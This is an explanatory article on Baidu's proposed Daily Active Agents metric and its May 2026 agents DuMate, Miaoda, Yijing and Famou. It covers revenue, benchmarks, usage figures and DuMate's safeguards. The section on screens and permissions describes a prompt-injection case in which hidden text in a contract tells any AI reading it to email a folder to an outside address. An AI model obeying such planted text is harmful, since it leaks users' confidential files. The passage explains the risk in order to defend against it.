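# Baidu's Daily Active Agents metric and the agents it launched in May 2026

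## What Baidu announced on 13 May 2026

Daily Active Agents (DAA) is a proposed measure of how much work artificial intelligence (AI) does. It counts the AI agents that work and deliver results on a given day. An AI agent is, roughly, a program that carries out a task, whereas a chatbot would only talk about it. Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, proposed DAA on 13 May 2026 at the company's annual developer conference in Beijing and argued that the AI industry should judge its success by it. At the same event, Baidu presented new versions of four of its agents: DuMate, Miaoda, Yijing and Famou.

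### Baidu and its business

Baidu began in 2000 as a search engine. Its main app, which combines search with a personalised feed, had 679 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Baidu's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of Baidu's revenue has long come from advertisers, who bid for places in the search results and the feed. They usually pay per click, according to Baidu's investor pages. The company also rents out computing power and AI models through its cloud business, sells subscriptions to software such as the storage service Baidu Drive, runs the driverless taxi service Apollo Go and controls iQIYI, a video streaming company listed separately on Nasdaq.

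Baidu's advertising business has been shrinking. Baidu (2026) reported total revenue of RMB 129.1 billion (about $18.5 billion) for 2025, 3% less than in 2024. In its annual report, the company blames a weak economy, in which customers spent less on advertising, and its conversion of search to AI, which it acknowledges has affected advertising revenue. By October 2025, about 70% of its mobile result pages contained AI-generated content. The revenue Baidu attributes to AI grew by 48% in 2025, to RMB 40.0 billion.

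Baidu usually gives its AI revenue as a share of General Business, its term for everything except iQIYI. The share was 26% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it passed half for the first time, reaching 52% on AI-powered revenue of RMB 13.6 billion, up 49% from a year earlier (Baidu, 2026). Baidu published these results on 18 May, five days after the conference, so the latest published share when Li spoke was 43%, for the last quarter of 2025.

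The RMB 13.6 billion in AI revenue is 52% of General Business revenue, but about 42% of the whole group's RMB 32.1 billion. AI's share of General Business rose partly because revenue from the older advertising services fell by 29% in a year, while General Business as a whole grew by only 2%. The split between AI and other revenue is based on Baidu's unaudited internal accounts.

Nor does "AI-powered" mean agents. The largest part, at RMB 8.8 billion, is AI Cloud Infra, the computing and platform services that Baidu provides to companies and public bodies. It grew by 79% in a year and supplied RMB 3.9 billion of the RMB 4.5 billion by which AI-powered revenue rose. AI Applications, the heading under which Baidu reports on DuMate, Miaoda and Famou, brought in RMB 2.5 billion, about the same as a year before. The remaining RMB 2.3 billion came from AI-native marketing, which includes digital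 humans and the agents that talk to an advertiser's potential customers. So in the spring of 2026, when Li proposed to count agents, Baidu's AI growth came overwhelmingly from its cloud. (Some of those cloud customers presumably run agents of their own, so the two are not wholly separate.)

The figures have changed little since then. Baidu (2026) reported an AI-powered share of 50% for the second quarter. On 16 November, it reported 53% for the third quarter, with AI Applications still flat year on year at RMB 2.6 billion (Baidu, 2026).

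### Agents, tokens and daily active users

A family moving house might have quotes from three removal firms, each in a separate file. If they ask a chatbot how to choose, it gives advice, perhaps a list of points to compare, but they still have to open the files, do the sums and reply to the firms. An agent with access to their computer can open the files, copy the prices into a spreadsheet, find that one quote leaves out insurance, look up the missing price on the firm's website and draft an email accepting the best offer.

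Both programs may run on the same language model. The agent adds tools, such as a browser or a spreadsheet program, and a loop in which the model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step, until the agent finishes the task or abandons it. Li drew a similar distinction at the conference, saying that AI was turning from chatbots into digital workers that call tools, break tasks down and carry out workflows, and that users would now pay for AI that gets things done (TechNode, 2026). The line between chatbots and agents is blurry. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers already uses a tool and takes more than one step, so whether it counts as an agent depends on the definition.

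A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers measure the use of their models in tokens and usually charge by the token. The chatbot's advice to the family might take several hundred tokens. The agent will normally use far more, because at each step the model has to read the task and the results so far. If it misreads a file and has to start again, it uses even more tokens with no added benefit to the family.

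Daily active users (DAU) are the distinct people or accounts that use a service on a given day. Someone who opens an app ten times that day counts once. Companies partly choose what to count. Baidu defines its monthly figure as the number of mobile devices that launched its apps during the month, so one person with two phones counts twice and two children who share a tablet count once. Many companies of the mobile internet era used DAU to guide their decisions because it reflected how much attention they had captured, according to KrASIA's *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI's next value metric*. Attention matters to companies that depend on advertising because it is more or less what they sell to advertisers.

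### The conference

Baidu's Create 2026 conference ran for two days at the China National Convention Center in Beijing, under the theme "Agents at Scale". In his opening speech on Wednesday 13 May, Li proposed measuring the health of an AI platform by its Daily Active Agents (DAA, 日活智能体数), "the number of agents actively working and delivering results" (Baidu, 2026), instead of the tokens it consumes. DAA, he proposed, should be to the agent era what daily active users (DAU) was to the mobile internet. According to the same press release, he also predicted that the worldwide count could eventually pass 10 billion.

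Accounts differ slightly on how firmly Li endorsed DAA. In the press release, Li argued that DAA is "the right metric". In UDN's *AI時代度量衡不是Token！百度李彥宏稱是「這個指標」* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from the same day, Li says that the yardstick of the AI era *may* be DAA and concedes that token consumption was closer to an industry consensus at the time. Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) reported the stronger claim the next day.

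The metric was part of a longer speech about what Li called self-evolution. In his account, agents move from waiting for instructions to acting on their own and learning from their surroundings. Individuals become "super individuals" who can each use a group of agents to do what used to take a team, and companies mix people and agents in the same working units. Baidu meant the products to fit this scheme, and it also announced a support programme for individual creators who work with DuMate.

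DuMate (百度搭子) is a general-purpose agent that reads the screen, operates software and processes files to finish office tasks. Miaoda (秒哒), which Baidu offers abroad as MeDo, is a coding agent that builds a working app from a plain-language description. Baidu Yijing (百度一镜) generates digital humans, which are presenters with a synthetic face, voice and gestures, for livestreams, videos and live conversation. Famou (伐谋) is what Baidu calls a self-evolving agent. Given a problem such as a port's loading schedule, it proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best ones over many rounds.

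All four products already existed, and Baidu announced mobile apps, business and international editions, and higher version numbers. Baidu dates DuMate's launch to March 2026, although TechNode called the May event its official debut. The press release describes the March version as a minimum viable product, meaning it had only the essential functions. Miaoda is older. Among its highlights for 2025, Baidu cited a November 2025 study of Chinese app-building tools by the market research firm IDC that included Miaoda. Yijing is a new name for Huiboxing (慧播星), a platform that mainly supplied presenters for shopping livestreams.

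| Agent | Before 13 May 2026 | Announced on 13 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate | First version, March 2026 | Mobile app that stays in step with the PC version |
| Miaoda | Available by 2025; built web apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) | Version 3.0, with its own mobile app, an enterprise edition and the ability to build stand-alone phone apps |
| Yijing | Huiboxing, mainly for shopping livestreams | New name, wider use in video and live interaction, and an international edition; 12 languages |
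| Famou | An earlier version | Version 2.0, which experts in production scheduling, process optimisation and logistics planning can use directly |

Huanqiu's *Create2026百度AI开发者大会* (2026), the fullest account of the Chinese side of the event, and Baidu's results release both list the new Miaoda as version 3.0. UDN lists it as 2.0, probably by mistake. Baidu launched a business edition of DuMate in June, later than Miaoda's. It replaced Famou 2.0 with version 3.0 in November, after about six months.

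### The cloud, the chips and the model

Li describes an agent as a program that stays online and works through a task over time, which takes more computing power than quickly answering a question. Baidu therefore relaunched its cloud business at the conference as a "new full-stack AI cloud" for running agents in large numbers. Customers build and run agents on a layer called Agent Infra, and AI Infra provides the computing underneath. The Baidu executive Shen Dou presented the relaunch, and the company showed more than 30 new functions across the cloud and its agents. Huanqiu reports that Shen's stated aim for Agent Infra was the best level of intelligence per token. Baidu's engineers were thus still using the token as a measure at the event where Li argued against it, but they treated it as a cost to keep down, which is consistent with Li's view.

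The chips come from Kunlunxin, Baidu's semiconductor subsidiary, which the company has planned since January 2026 to spin off and list separately. At the conference, Baidu said it had switched on the Tianchi 256, a "supernode" that links 256 Kunlunxin chips to work as one large machine, and that sales would begin in June. UDN also listed the newer M100 and M300 chips as in volume production. That was premature for at least the M100, because in November Baidu still expected it to be ready for volume production only by the end of 2026.

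Baidu had released ERNIE 5.1, the language model it presented as the newest layer of this stack, four days earlier, on 9 May. According to the company's account in CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026), Baidu built the model from the best-performing substructures of its predecessor, ERNIE 5.0. Compared with ERNIE 5.0, it has a third as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses about half as many when it runs, which should make it cheaper to use. Baidu says that pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, cost about 6% of what comparable models in the industry need. That figure is hard to interpret because ERNIE 5.1 inherits its structure from a larger model whose training Baidu had already paid for. If the 6% excludes that earlier cost, it understates what it would cost to build such a model from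 nothing. Baidu also said that a cluster of Kunlunxin chips had supported the training of "a key model" in the ERNIE 5.1 series, which is a narrower claim than saying the whole series was trained on them.

LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, placed ERNIE 5.1 first among Chinese models for text. Baidu's press release includes this ranking but omits the model's overall position, which was 13th in the world when LMArena announced the result on 29 April in *Ernie-5.1 from @ErnieforDevs lands at #13 in Text Arena* (2026). On the site's separate ranking for search, the model was fourth in the world and again first among Chinese models. By November, Baidu had moved on to a preview of its successor, ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

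## DuMate, the general-purpose agent

DuMate, Baidu's general-purpose agent, runs on the user's computer and works with the programs and files there. Its Chinese name, 百度搭子 (Baidu Dazi), uses a colloquial word for a companion in one particular activity, such as lunch or the gym.

DuMate can also connect to a company's business systems, according to Baidu. If a program offers no such connection, an agent can operate it by reading the screen. The agent takes a screenshot, the model picks out the right button or field, and the software clicks or types. This is slower than a direct connection, and a misread button can spoil the task, but it works with almost any program. DuMate has handled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files directly since its launch on 23 March 2026, according to ChinaZ's *百度DuMate正式上线并全量开放*. The article also lists tidying folders, combining data from several sources into charts,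 and filling in forms. TechNode adds customer service cases and posters.

Baidu marketed the March version as the first Chinese enterprise-grade edition of OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness. A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent. DuMate's harness can run different models, and users can extend DuMate with skills, which are packages of instructions and tools for a particular kind of job.

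### A folder of contracts

Suppose an office manager has 60 supplier contracts in one folder and wants them sorted by expiry date, with a report on which to renew. The steps below are a reconstruction. The file handling follows ChinaZ's account, and the research follows the design in *DuMate-DeepResearch* (Baidu DuMate Team, 2026), a technical report on the part of DuMate that researches questions on the web.

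1. The manager types the request into the phone app. The work happens on the office computer, and the phone shows its progress.
2. DuMate's software works out what the request involves and how sensitive it is. Private operations stay on the computer, while complex reasoning goes to the cloud. A module called the Router turns the request into a structured description. If something is missing, such as whether contracts that renew automatically should count as expiring, it puts a question to the manager.
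3. DuMate reads the contracts, provided that the manager has given it access to that folder. It copies each supplier's name, price and expiry date into a spreadsheet and moves the files into subfolders. If it finds a duplicate and proposes to delete it, it must wait for the manager's approval.
4. For the report, the model draws up a plan in the form of a graph, which records which sub-tasks depend on which. The search for current cleaning prices can start at once, but the comparison with the contract price has to wait for the result. A separate check can send a proposed step back for revision before any tool runs.
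5. DuMate starts a sub-agent for each open-ended question. The sub-agent writes queries for Baidu Search, reads the results, rewrites the queries if necessary and returns its sources with a summary. In the DuMate Team's tests, each sub-agent had up to ten rounds, with three queries a round and three results a query, so it could look at 90 results at most. Several can run at once, and none can start further agents.
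6. After each cycle, the model lists what the evidence still lacks and revises the plan. The search ends when it finds no important gap, or after 15 cycles. The model then writes the report to an outline it fixed early on, and another tool turns the text into a web page or slides.
7. The manager asks DuMate to email the report to the finance director. Because this sends data out of the computer, DuMate must ask for approval again.

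The sub-agents keep failures contained. If one finds only dead links, the main agent can plan around it without losing the rest of the work. The approvals are meant to prevent actions that are hard to undo, but they don't catch ordinary mistakes. If DuMate misreads an expiry date in step 3, it has no reason to ask for approval, and the wrong date goes into the report. The manager still has to check the spreadsheet against at least some of the contracts.

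### Screens, files and permission

An agent that reads screens can see messages from people who never agreed to share anything with Baidu. If it can also open files and send email, it can do damage quickly. ChinaZ reported that Baidu described four safeguards at the launch: a sandbox that separates DuMate's work from the rest of the computer; required approval before it deletes files, changes the system or sends data out; permissions set folder by folder; and a record of its operations that a company can audit.

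The sandbox is the hardest of these to assess. Baidu claimed that tasks run in a closed loop, without affecting the local environment or leaking data. But an agent that reorganises a folder or operates the user's accounting software has to act outside the sandbox at some point, and a more useful agent does so more often. For such tasks, the folder permissions and approvals probably matter more than the sandbox.

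Approval before data leaves the computer matters especially because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in material it will read. A supplier's contract could contain, in tiny print, an instruction for any AI that opens it to email the whole folder to an outside address. A language model can follow such a line as if it were part of its task. With DuMate, the manager should then see a request to send files to an unknown address and refuse it. This works as long as people read the requests, which gets harder when an agent makes many in a day.

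Huanqiu's *百度搭子DuMate一天连登PinchBench与DeepResearch双榜首,成全球最能打的龙虾* (2026) describes a system that judges sensitivity automatically, so the user never has to switch between the computer and the cloud. This is convenient, but it leaves the software to determine what counts as private. If it misjudges a contract, confidential terms may go to the cloud without the user noticing. DuMate also uses the user's past behaviour to guess what background a task needs, and Baidu improves the harness using records of earlier tasks. Both depend on keeping some history of what people do at work, so a company considering DuMate would want to know where that history is stored and for how long.

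Some outside evidence on DuMate's security comes from two evaluations by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Huanqiu reported in May that DuMate had passed both with the highest grade. Huanqiu doesn't say what the evaluations covered, so they show little about prompt injection or the sorting of private data.

### The second entry point

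Li describes chatbots as the first entry point to AI, where people go to find information, and general-purpose agents as the second, where they go to get tasks done. In the Chinese internet business, an entry point (入口) is where users start and where its owner can direct them to other services. Baidu's search box was one of the most valuable entry points in China. According to Huanqiu, one theme of the May conference was that the general-purpose agent is the entry point to AI.

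DuMate is Baidu's candidate for that position. Its built-in skills include Baidu's AI search, Miaoda, Famou and the encyclopedia Baidu Baike, as etnet reported in *【ＡＩ】百度慧播星升級為數字人平台「百度一鏡」，DuMate移動端App同步亮相* (2026). The office manager could ask in the same window for a small app that warns of expiring contracts, and DuMate would use Miaoda to build it. DuMate could send a question about the cheapest delivery schedule to Famou. The manager wouldn't need to know which agent did the work, but anyone counting agents would, because one request may start several.

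The idea makes sense for jobs that span several programs, because a general agent can carry results from one to the next. It is less convincing as a prediction that each user or company will settle on a single agent. Baidu said in August that companies buying AI office software tend to try and compare several suppliers, according to Caixin's *百度智能体应用“百度搭子”主攻专业办公 发布15个行业套件* (2026). Li Jingqiu, DuMate's product architect, expected competition to depend on how well agents complete specialist work. Baidu released 15 industry suites for DuMate the same day. Three months after presenting DuMate as the entry point for everything, the company was selling it partly on its expertise in particular industries.

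An agent that completes a task on its own also leaves far less room for advertisements than a page of search results, so Baidu has to persuade users or their employers to pay for the work.

### From March to November

Huanqiu reported in May that Baidu had released a new version of DuMate every day since its launch, so individual version numbers mean little. According to a summary of QbitAI's *打工人五一自救指南* (2026), by late April users could also direct DuMate remotely through chat apps, and Baidu offered free credits alongside a subscription. The phone app followed in May and the enterprise edition in June.

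Baidu then began folding its other work tools into DuMate. TechNode's *Baidu Reportedly Folds Internal Agent dodo into Baidu Dazi* (2026) described the transfer of staff and resources from dodo, Baidu's internal office agent. Baidu confirmed in November that DuMate had absorbed functions from dodo, the coding assistant Comate and Miaoda during the third quarter. It announced another DuMate upgrade at its Baidu World event on 12 November, according to RTTNews' *Baidu Unveils AI Lineup With ERNIE 5.5 Flash Model And Token Exchange* (2026).

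DuMate had 6.74 million monthly active desktop users in July, up more than 1,000% from June, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Shifts AI Agent Dumate Toward Industry-Specific Workflows* (2026). That means it had fewer than about 613,000 in June. For comparison, the main Baidu app had 604 million monthly users in September.

Baidu said on its third-quarter earnings call that DuMate's monthly users grew more than 30-fold between the end of the second quarter and September, according to ITBear's *百度度目月活环比增超30倍 企业版加速落地* (2026). If DuMate had around 600,000 monthly users in June, it would have had roughly 18 million in September. This estimate is rough because the June figure is itself an inference, and the July count covers desktop users while the September growth rate may include phones.

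Baidu attributed none of this growth to large-scale marketing or to traffic from its big consumer apps. It called next-day retention encouraging but gave no percentage, at least in ITBear's account, which misspells several product names and may rest on an automatic transcript. The monthly user count doesn't distinguish people who gave DuMate a task every working day from those who tried it once. The number of completed tasks would be more informative, especially since Baidu wants the industry to count work delivered.

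The growth has not yet made a visible difference to revenue either. Revenue from AI Applications, the category that includes DuMate, grew by only 1% from the second quarter to the third. Some of the new users may still be on free credits, and DuMate's sales could be rising while sales of older products in the category fall. Baidu's management told investors in November that AI-native applications were at an early commercial stage and that charging methods would vary by product.

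### The benchmarks behind the claim

In its press release of 13 May, Baidu claimed state-of-the-art results for DuMate on several international agent benchmarks without naming them. Two of them were almost certainly PinchBench and DeepResearch Bench, since Huanqiu had reported on 8 May that DuMate ranked first on both. In June, the DuMate Team reported a result on a third benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II.

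| Benchmark | Published | DuMate | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 8 May 2026 | 93.3% | OpenAI 91.6%, Anthropic 89.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 8 May 2026 | 58.03% | ZTE Nebula 57.27%, OpenAI 46.45% |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 5 June 2026 | 61.95% | iFlow-Researcher 59.91%, OpenAI 45.40% |

PinchBench is the closest of the three to office work. Its 147 tasks include scheduling meetings, sorting email and managing files. DuMate took three of the top five places, including the first two, with 93.3% and 93.2%. If every task carries the same weight, its best score beats OpenAI's 91.6% by only two or three tasks.

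It is also unclear whether the ranking is a fair comparison. PinchBench measures how well a language model performs as the "brain" of an OpenClaw agent. Normally the harness stays the same and the model changes, as zhangshuibai explains in *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*. With DuMate, Baidu changed the harness. According to Huanqiu, the OpenAI and Anthropic scores came from the same models that DuMate used, which would mean that the winning entries ran on American models, not Baidu's ERNIE. Sing Tao Headline's *百度DuMate膺全球智能体评测榜首 超越OpenAI及Anthropic* (2026) describes the models only as comparable. If Huanqiu is right, the result is decent evidence that Baidu built a good harness, but it doesn't show how good Baidu's own model is.

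According to PinchBench's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, its team conducts the official runs on standard hardware, while other people can submit results that the site marks as unofficial. Neither news report specifies whether DuMate's results were official.

The two research benchmarks test the writing of long reports, not the operation of a computer. DeepResearch Bench sets 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and a language model judges each report against a reference report, so 58.03% is not a success rate. DuMate came first for comprehensiveness and insight but not for readability or following instructions. Its large lead over OpenAI looks less impressive because the OpenAI score comes from the benchmark's original 2025 paper. ZTE's system, the more relevant rival, was less than a point behind. When the DuMate Team used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of their usual model to write the final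 report, the score fell to 57.21%, just below ZTE's.

DeepResearch Bench II is more concrete, with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from expert reports across 132 tasks. DuMate met 57.58% of the criteria for finding the right information, the best result in the comparison. The DuMate Team tested DuMate itself and took rivals' scores from the benchmark's published results.

These are the latest traceable scores for DuMate on all three benchmarks, and it is unclear whether it still leads any of them. PinchBench adds new models continuously, so a ranking from May is a poor guide to the standings in December. In August Baidu launched its own leaderboard, which TechNode's *Baidu launches DuMateBench benchmark for real-world AI agent delivery* (2026) describes as a test of whether agents complete real tasks and deliver usable output. That is the right thing to test, but Baidu both runs the benchmark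 and competes in it. An independent trial of DuMate on ordinary office work would be more useful than any of these rankings, but none appears to have been published.

### Rival office agents

DuMate's most obvious Chinese competitors are Alibaba's QwenWork and ByteDance's Doubao Work. All three target white-collar workers, a market that Caixin Global puts at more than 120 million people, most of whom have yet to adopt such a product. Baidu gives DuMate its search engine, while Alibaba, which runs China's best-known shopping sites, added e-commerce functions to QwenWork in November. According to headlines on ITBear, ByteDance opened Doubao Work to several models the same month, and the cost of common agent tasks fell.

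The closest thing to a direct comparison is DeepResearch Bench II, where ByteDance's Doubao Deep Research scored 40.99% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Deep Research scored 39.25%, about 20 points below DuMate. But these scores, listed by June, are for the companies' research tools and don't show how well QwenWork or Doubao Work would handle the folder of contracts.

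## Miaoda, the agent that builds apps

Miaoda, the coding agent that DuMate can call on, is also a separate product for people who can't code. Baidu launched it in March 2025 as its first no-code platform, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Users described a web page, mini-game or simple app in plain text, and Miaoda generated the code using Baidu's ERNIE model. Baidu's *Overview*, part of the documentation for the international version, MeDo, lists much the same uses: landing pages, surveys, websites, mini-games and small utilities.

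Many chatbots can write code too, but a beginner may not know what to do with it. 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜手搓应用的“少年天团”在WAIC集体“出道”* (2026) describes an eight-year-old in Shanghai who designed a flying game to help him learn Chinese characters. ChatGPT wrote the code, but he couldn't get it running. Miaoda also took care of everything between the code and a working game, so he could play it as soon as it was finished.

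### From a request to a running app

HK01's *8歲也能寫APP？* (2026) reported that an eight-year-old at the May conference gave Miaoda simple spoken instructions and it built an app for sharing umbrellas at school. The stages below are those Miaoda is supposed to cover, and the details of the umbrella app are illustrative.

A request to "let us share umbrellas" is too vague to program because it doesn't specify whether pupils lend umbrellas or walk home under the same one, who may see the list, or what happens when an umbrella goes missing. Miaoda has to ask the child or assume an answer. Assuming is quicker, but a wrong guess at this stage affects every later step.

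The agent then designs the pages and the data. The umbrella app might need one page that lists the available umbrellas and another for offering one. Its database would have a row for each umbrella, recording its owner, its location and whether somebody has taken it. An app's front end is the part users see, and its back end is the part that stores and checks the data. Miaoda generates both, and a database if necessary, according to Xinmin (2026).

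Next, Miaoda writes the code and tests it. A good test for this app would have two pupils claim the last umbrella at the same moment. The back end should accept only one claim. If it accepts both, the agent has to find the fault, fix the code and run the test again.

The child can then try a preview and ask for changes, such as bigger buttons. In MeDo, users can also drag parts of a page, and the documentation includes tips for editing with screenshots. Once the app is good enough, the child publishes it. Somebody still has to update it later or take it offline, and MeDo's documentation explains how.

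Miaoda divides this work among several agents. 紫牛新闻 compares them to a product team that covers requirements, interface design, coding, testing and deployment. On Product Hunt's *MeDo by Baidu* page, a user asked how MeDo would handle something as complex as a marketplace. Shawn Zhu, MeDo's head of product, replied that it splits complex logic into modular tasks and gives each to a specialised sub-agent.

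It is unclear from these descriptions how independent the testing is. If the testing agent misreads the request in the same way as the coding agent, the app can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. The child would probably notice if pupils couldn't return an umbrella, but a mistake in who can read the database would be much harder to spot.

### The releases of May and July 2026

In May, Baidu released a Miaoda phone app and an enterprise edition of Miaoda. Baidu describes the phone app as a tool for "vibe coding", which means building software by describing what you want and judging the result, usually without reading the code. With the phone app, people who don't own a computer can make software and change it as soon as they notice a problem.

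Baidu's announcement names the enterprise edition but lists none of its features, so it is much less clear what that edition adds. A company would presumably want to control who can publish an app and which internal data the app can reach, since otherwise any employee could accidentally put a customer list online.

Version 3.5 followed on 18 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 雷峰网's *百度秒哒发布3.5版本，市场份额位居中国AI原生无代码应用生成平台第一* (2026) lists six additions:

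- an agent that helps an app attract visitors from search engines
- one-step packaging for iPhones
- a back end that several apps can share
- skills generated from a single sentence
- separate database environments
- different levels of back-end resources

Separate database environments usually let a developer test a change without touching the live data, which is useful once an app has users whose records matter. Most of the other additions also make more sense for an app that someone intends to keep.

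### The 90% claim

Baidu says Miaoda generated 90% of the code for its own phone app. Some reports could be read as claiming more. TechNode wrote that the product reportedly generates around 90% of its own code, which could be taken to include the whole Miaoda system. UDN gave the 90% figure right after describing how users generate apps, so a reader might think it referred to those apps. Much of the difficult work, such as running the model and hosting the finished apps, presumably happens on Baidu's servers rather than in the phone app.

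Baidu also doesn't explain how it measured the share. The usual method is to count lines of code, but a single line that decides whether one user can open another's files can matter more than hundreds of routine lines for a settings page. The timing of the count matters too, because the finished code would look the same whether engineers accepted the first version of a page or rejected five and kept the sixth.

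The share also leaves out most of the work other than writing code. Somebody had to decide what the app should do, judge the design, review the code and test it on different phones. Suppose a project takes twelve weeks, four of them spent writing code. If an agent does 90% of the writing in almost no time, the project still takes 8.4 weeks, a saving of 30%, and reviewing the generated code may use up some of that.

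Delivery time is a better measure, and Baidu has published a figure for a different team, its digital-human department, which uses an in-house agent called BiuBiuAgent. According to a promotional feature on Caixin's website, one new graduate took a day to finish a job that used to take five kinds of specialist at least ten days. Across the department's 564 rounds of product development in the third quarter, however, delivery time fell by 28.8%, a substantial gain but far smaller than the graduate's example suggests.

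Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of what Miaoda can do for a beginner. Baidu's own staff made the phone app, and they could presumably recognise bad code and write the remaining 10% themselves.

### How many people use the apps

Baidu has published several figures on Miaoda, but they are hard to combine.

| Date | Published figure |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Monthly users up by roughly 70% in a quarter; 91% of users not programmers; apps had served more than 10 million people in total |
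| 13 May 2026 | Apps had served more than 10 million people in total and were "worth" RMB 5 billion |
| 18 July 2026 | More than 35 million people served in total; 3.5 million apps "with commercial value"; nearly 200,000 people using them each day |

The 70% is Baidu's own figure, and without a starting number, readers can't use it to work out how many people use Miaoda. They can't work that out from Miaoda's market share either. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put that share at 33.4% by monthly users for the first half of 2026, the largest in China, but only among "AI-native no-code app generation platforms", a fairly narrow category.

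Both etnet and 紫牛新闻 make clear that the totals for people served refer to those who use the finished apps. These totals are hard to reconcile with the daily figure. Going from 10 million to 35 million between 13 May and 18 July would take about 380,000 new people a day, almost twice the number who reportedly use the apps each day. The May total was probably out of date, since Xinmin had already reported more than 10 million in March, but even counting from March, the apps would have needed over 210,000 new people a day. Perhaps the earlier totals were well above 10 million, or the cumulative figure counts some people more than once.

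The daily figure is the most informative, at one user for every 17 or 18 apps. If each person opens only one app, at least 94% of the apps have no users on a typical day. If each person opens three, at least 83% have none. This makes it puzzling that Baidu credits all 3.5 million with commercial value. The valuation of RMB 5 billion is also hard to interpret. If it reflects what the apps would once have cost to commission, it is much higher than what anyone would pay for them now.

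The July figures are the latest that can be traced. Because DuMate absorbed some of Miaoda's functions in the third quarter, a future count of Miaoda's users may miss people who build apps through DuMate.

### The argument for disposable software

At the May conference, Li argued that coding agents make "disposable software" reasonable. One of his Chinese terms, 日抛型软件, borrows the word for contact lenses that people wear for a day and throw away. His argument runs roughly as follows:

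1. People without coding skills can now make apps.
2. The cost of developing an app is falling to almost nothing.
3. So it becomes reasonable to make an app for a single use and then discard it.
4. So the software market could grow tenfold.

There is decent evidence that people without coding skills can make apps with Miaoda. If Baidu's figure is right, 91% of Miaoda's users aren't programmers. Xinmin reports that one user, an elderly man in a Hainan village, built a digital museum that gets more than 1,000 visits a day, and another, a petroleum engineer, replaced expensive outsourced software with a system for optimising an oil field's production. These are success stories, though, and don't show how many people tried and gave up.

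A beginner's software is also easy to overestimate when judged by what appears on the screen. The boy with the umbrella app also built what 紫牛新闻 calls an operating system, with a recycle bin, a desktop pet and a function for blocking his parents. An operating system in the usual sense controls a computer's hardware, and this is almost certainly an app that looks and behaves like a desktop. That is still impressive for an eight-year-old.

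This matters most for security. Suppose the umbrella app shows pupils only first names, but its database also holds surnames, classes and the times children walk home. If the access rules are wrong, a stranger could download all of it, and the app would still look normal to the child who made it. Professional programmers make such mistakes too, but they know to check for them.

A defender of Li's view could reply that the platform should handle security, just as website builders run the servers for their customers. Baidu could set safe access rules by default and check every app before it goes online. This is probably the right approach and would help with common mistakes, but Baidu can't always tell whether a list of names is meant to be public. Baidu would also be responsible for a great many apps at once, and a flaw in a shared component could affect every app that uses it.

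The claim about cost is right for writing code. 紫牛新闻 compares about RMB 20,000 and four months for traditional development with less than RMB 50 and an hour for Miaoda. It gives no source, and the difference presumably depends on the app, but it is hard to dispute that Miaoda is cheaper and faster. MeDo offered 2,000 credits for $5, plus 100 free credits a day.

In at least one case, the price of an app has fallen much less than the cost of generating it. Xinmin describes a Beijing entrepreneur who took orders for software, built three apps with Miaoda and earned RMB 150,000. He or she earned an average of RMB 50,000 per app, more than a thousand times the supposed cost of generating one. The apps may have been unusually large, but more likely the clients were largely paying for someone to work out what they needed, check the result and take the blame if it failed. Some clients will learn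 to do this themselves, which should lower prices but will take up their own time.

Upkeep is usually a large part of what software costs, because phones, browsers and outside services change. Disposable software has an advantage here, because an app made for a single afternoon doesn't have to work on next year's version of iOS. MeDo's documentation gives the example of an invitation to a flower viewing, which nobody needs to maintain after the event.

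Somebody has to delete the app, however. If the invitation collected phone numbers and its maker forgets about it, the numbers may stay online with nobody looking after them. Baidu could reduce this problem by giving single-use apps an expiry date, after which the platform would remove the app and its data.

Whether a single-use app makes sense also depends on the alternatives. Friends can plan a flower viewing in a group chat, and a general-purpose agent such as DuMate can often do a one-off calculation without building an app. Disposable apps make the most sense when several people need to enter or see the same information for a short time, as in a survey or a sign-up sheet for a school trip.

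Baidu's usage figures are compatible with Li's idea, but they don't confirm it. Most apps should be idle on any given day if people make them for one occasion, but the same would be true if people had tried Miaoda out of curiosity and never used the result. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if Baidu published how many apps served their purpose before they fell out of use, or at least how many were ever opened by someone other than their maker.

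Most of the examples that Baidu and the press have chosen, however, are useful because they last, including the museum, the oil-field system and a food stall's ordering program. Even the umbrella app, which the boy built at the event where Li praised disposable software, seems to have lasted, since 雷峰网 reported in July that he was still improving it. So far, the clearer benefit of cheap development is that people who could never have afforded to commission software can now have durable programs.

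The tenfold prediction is the weakest part of the argument, because Li's "market" could mean several things. The number of apps could easily grow tenfold, but HK01 reports that the claim refers to the market's potential size and commercial value, where tenfold growth is much harder to achieve. If the price of an app fell from RMB 20,000 to RMB 50, people would have to buy 4,000 times as many apps for total spending to rise tenfold.

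Li could answer that the money will come from elsewhere, such as subscriptions to the tools, hosting, or sales made through the apps. Baidu seems to be counting on something like this. On the second-quarter earnings call, its chief financial officer, Haijian He, told analysts that many of its AI applications keep their users and rely mainly on subscriptions, according to IT之家's *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录* (2026). Baidu could profit from disposable apps without selling any, as long as people keep paying for Miaoda. But Baidu's AI Applications revenue has stayed flat so far.

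## Famou and Yijing, agents for industry and for video

Famou, Baidu's agent for industrial problems, writes hundreds or thousands of programs for the same problem and keeps the ones that do best, whereas Miaoda writes one program and corrects it until it works. Famou's name is a phrase from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* that means roughly "attack the enemy's plans". Baidu sells the agent for problems where a workable answer is easy to find but the best one is very hard to find, such as deciding the order in which ships use a berth. The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four ships to more than two quintillion for twenty.

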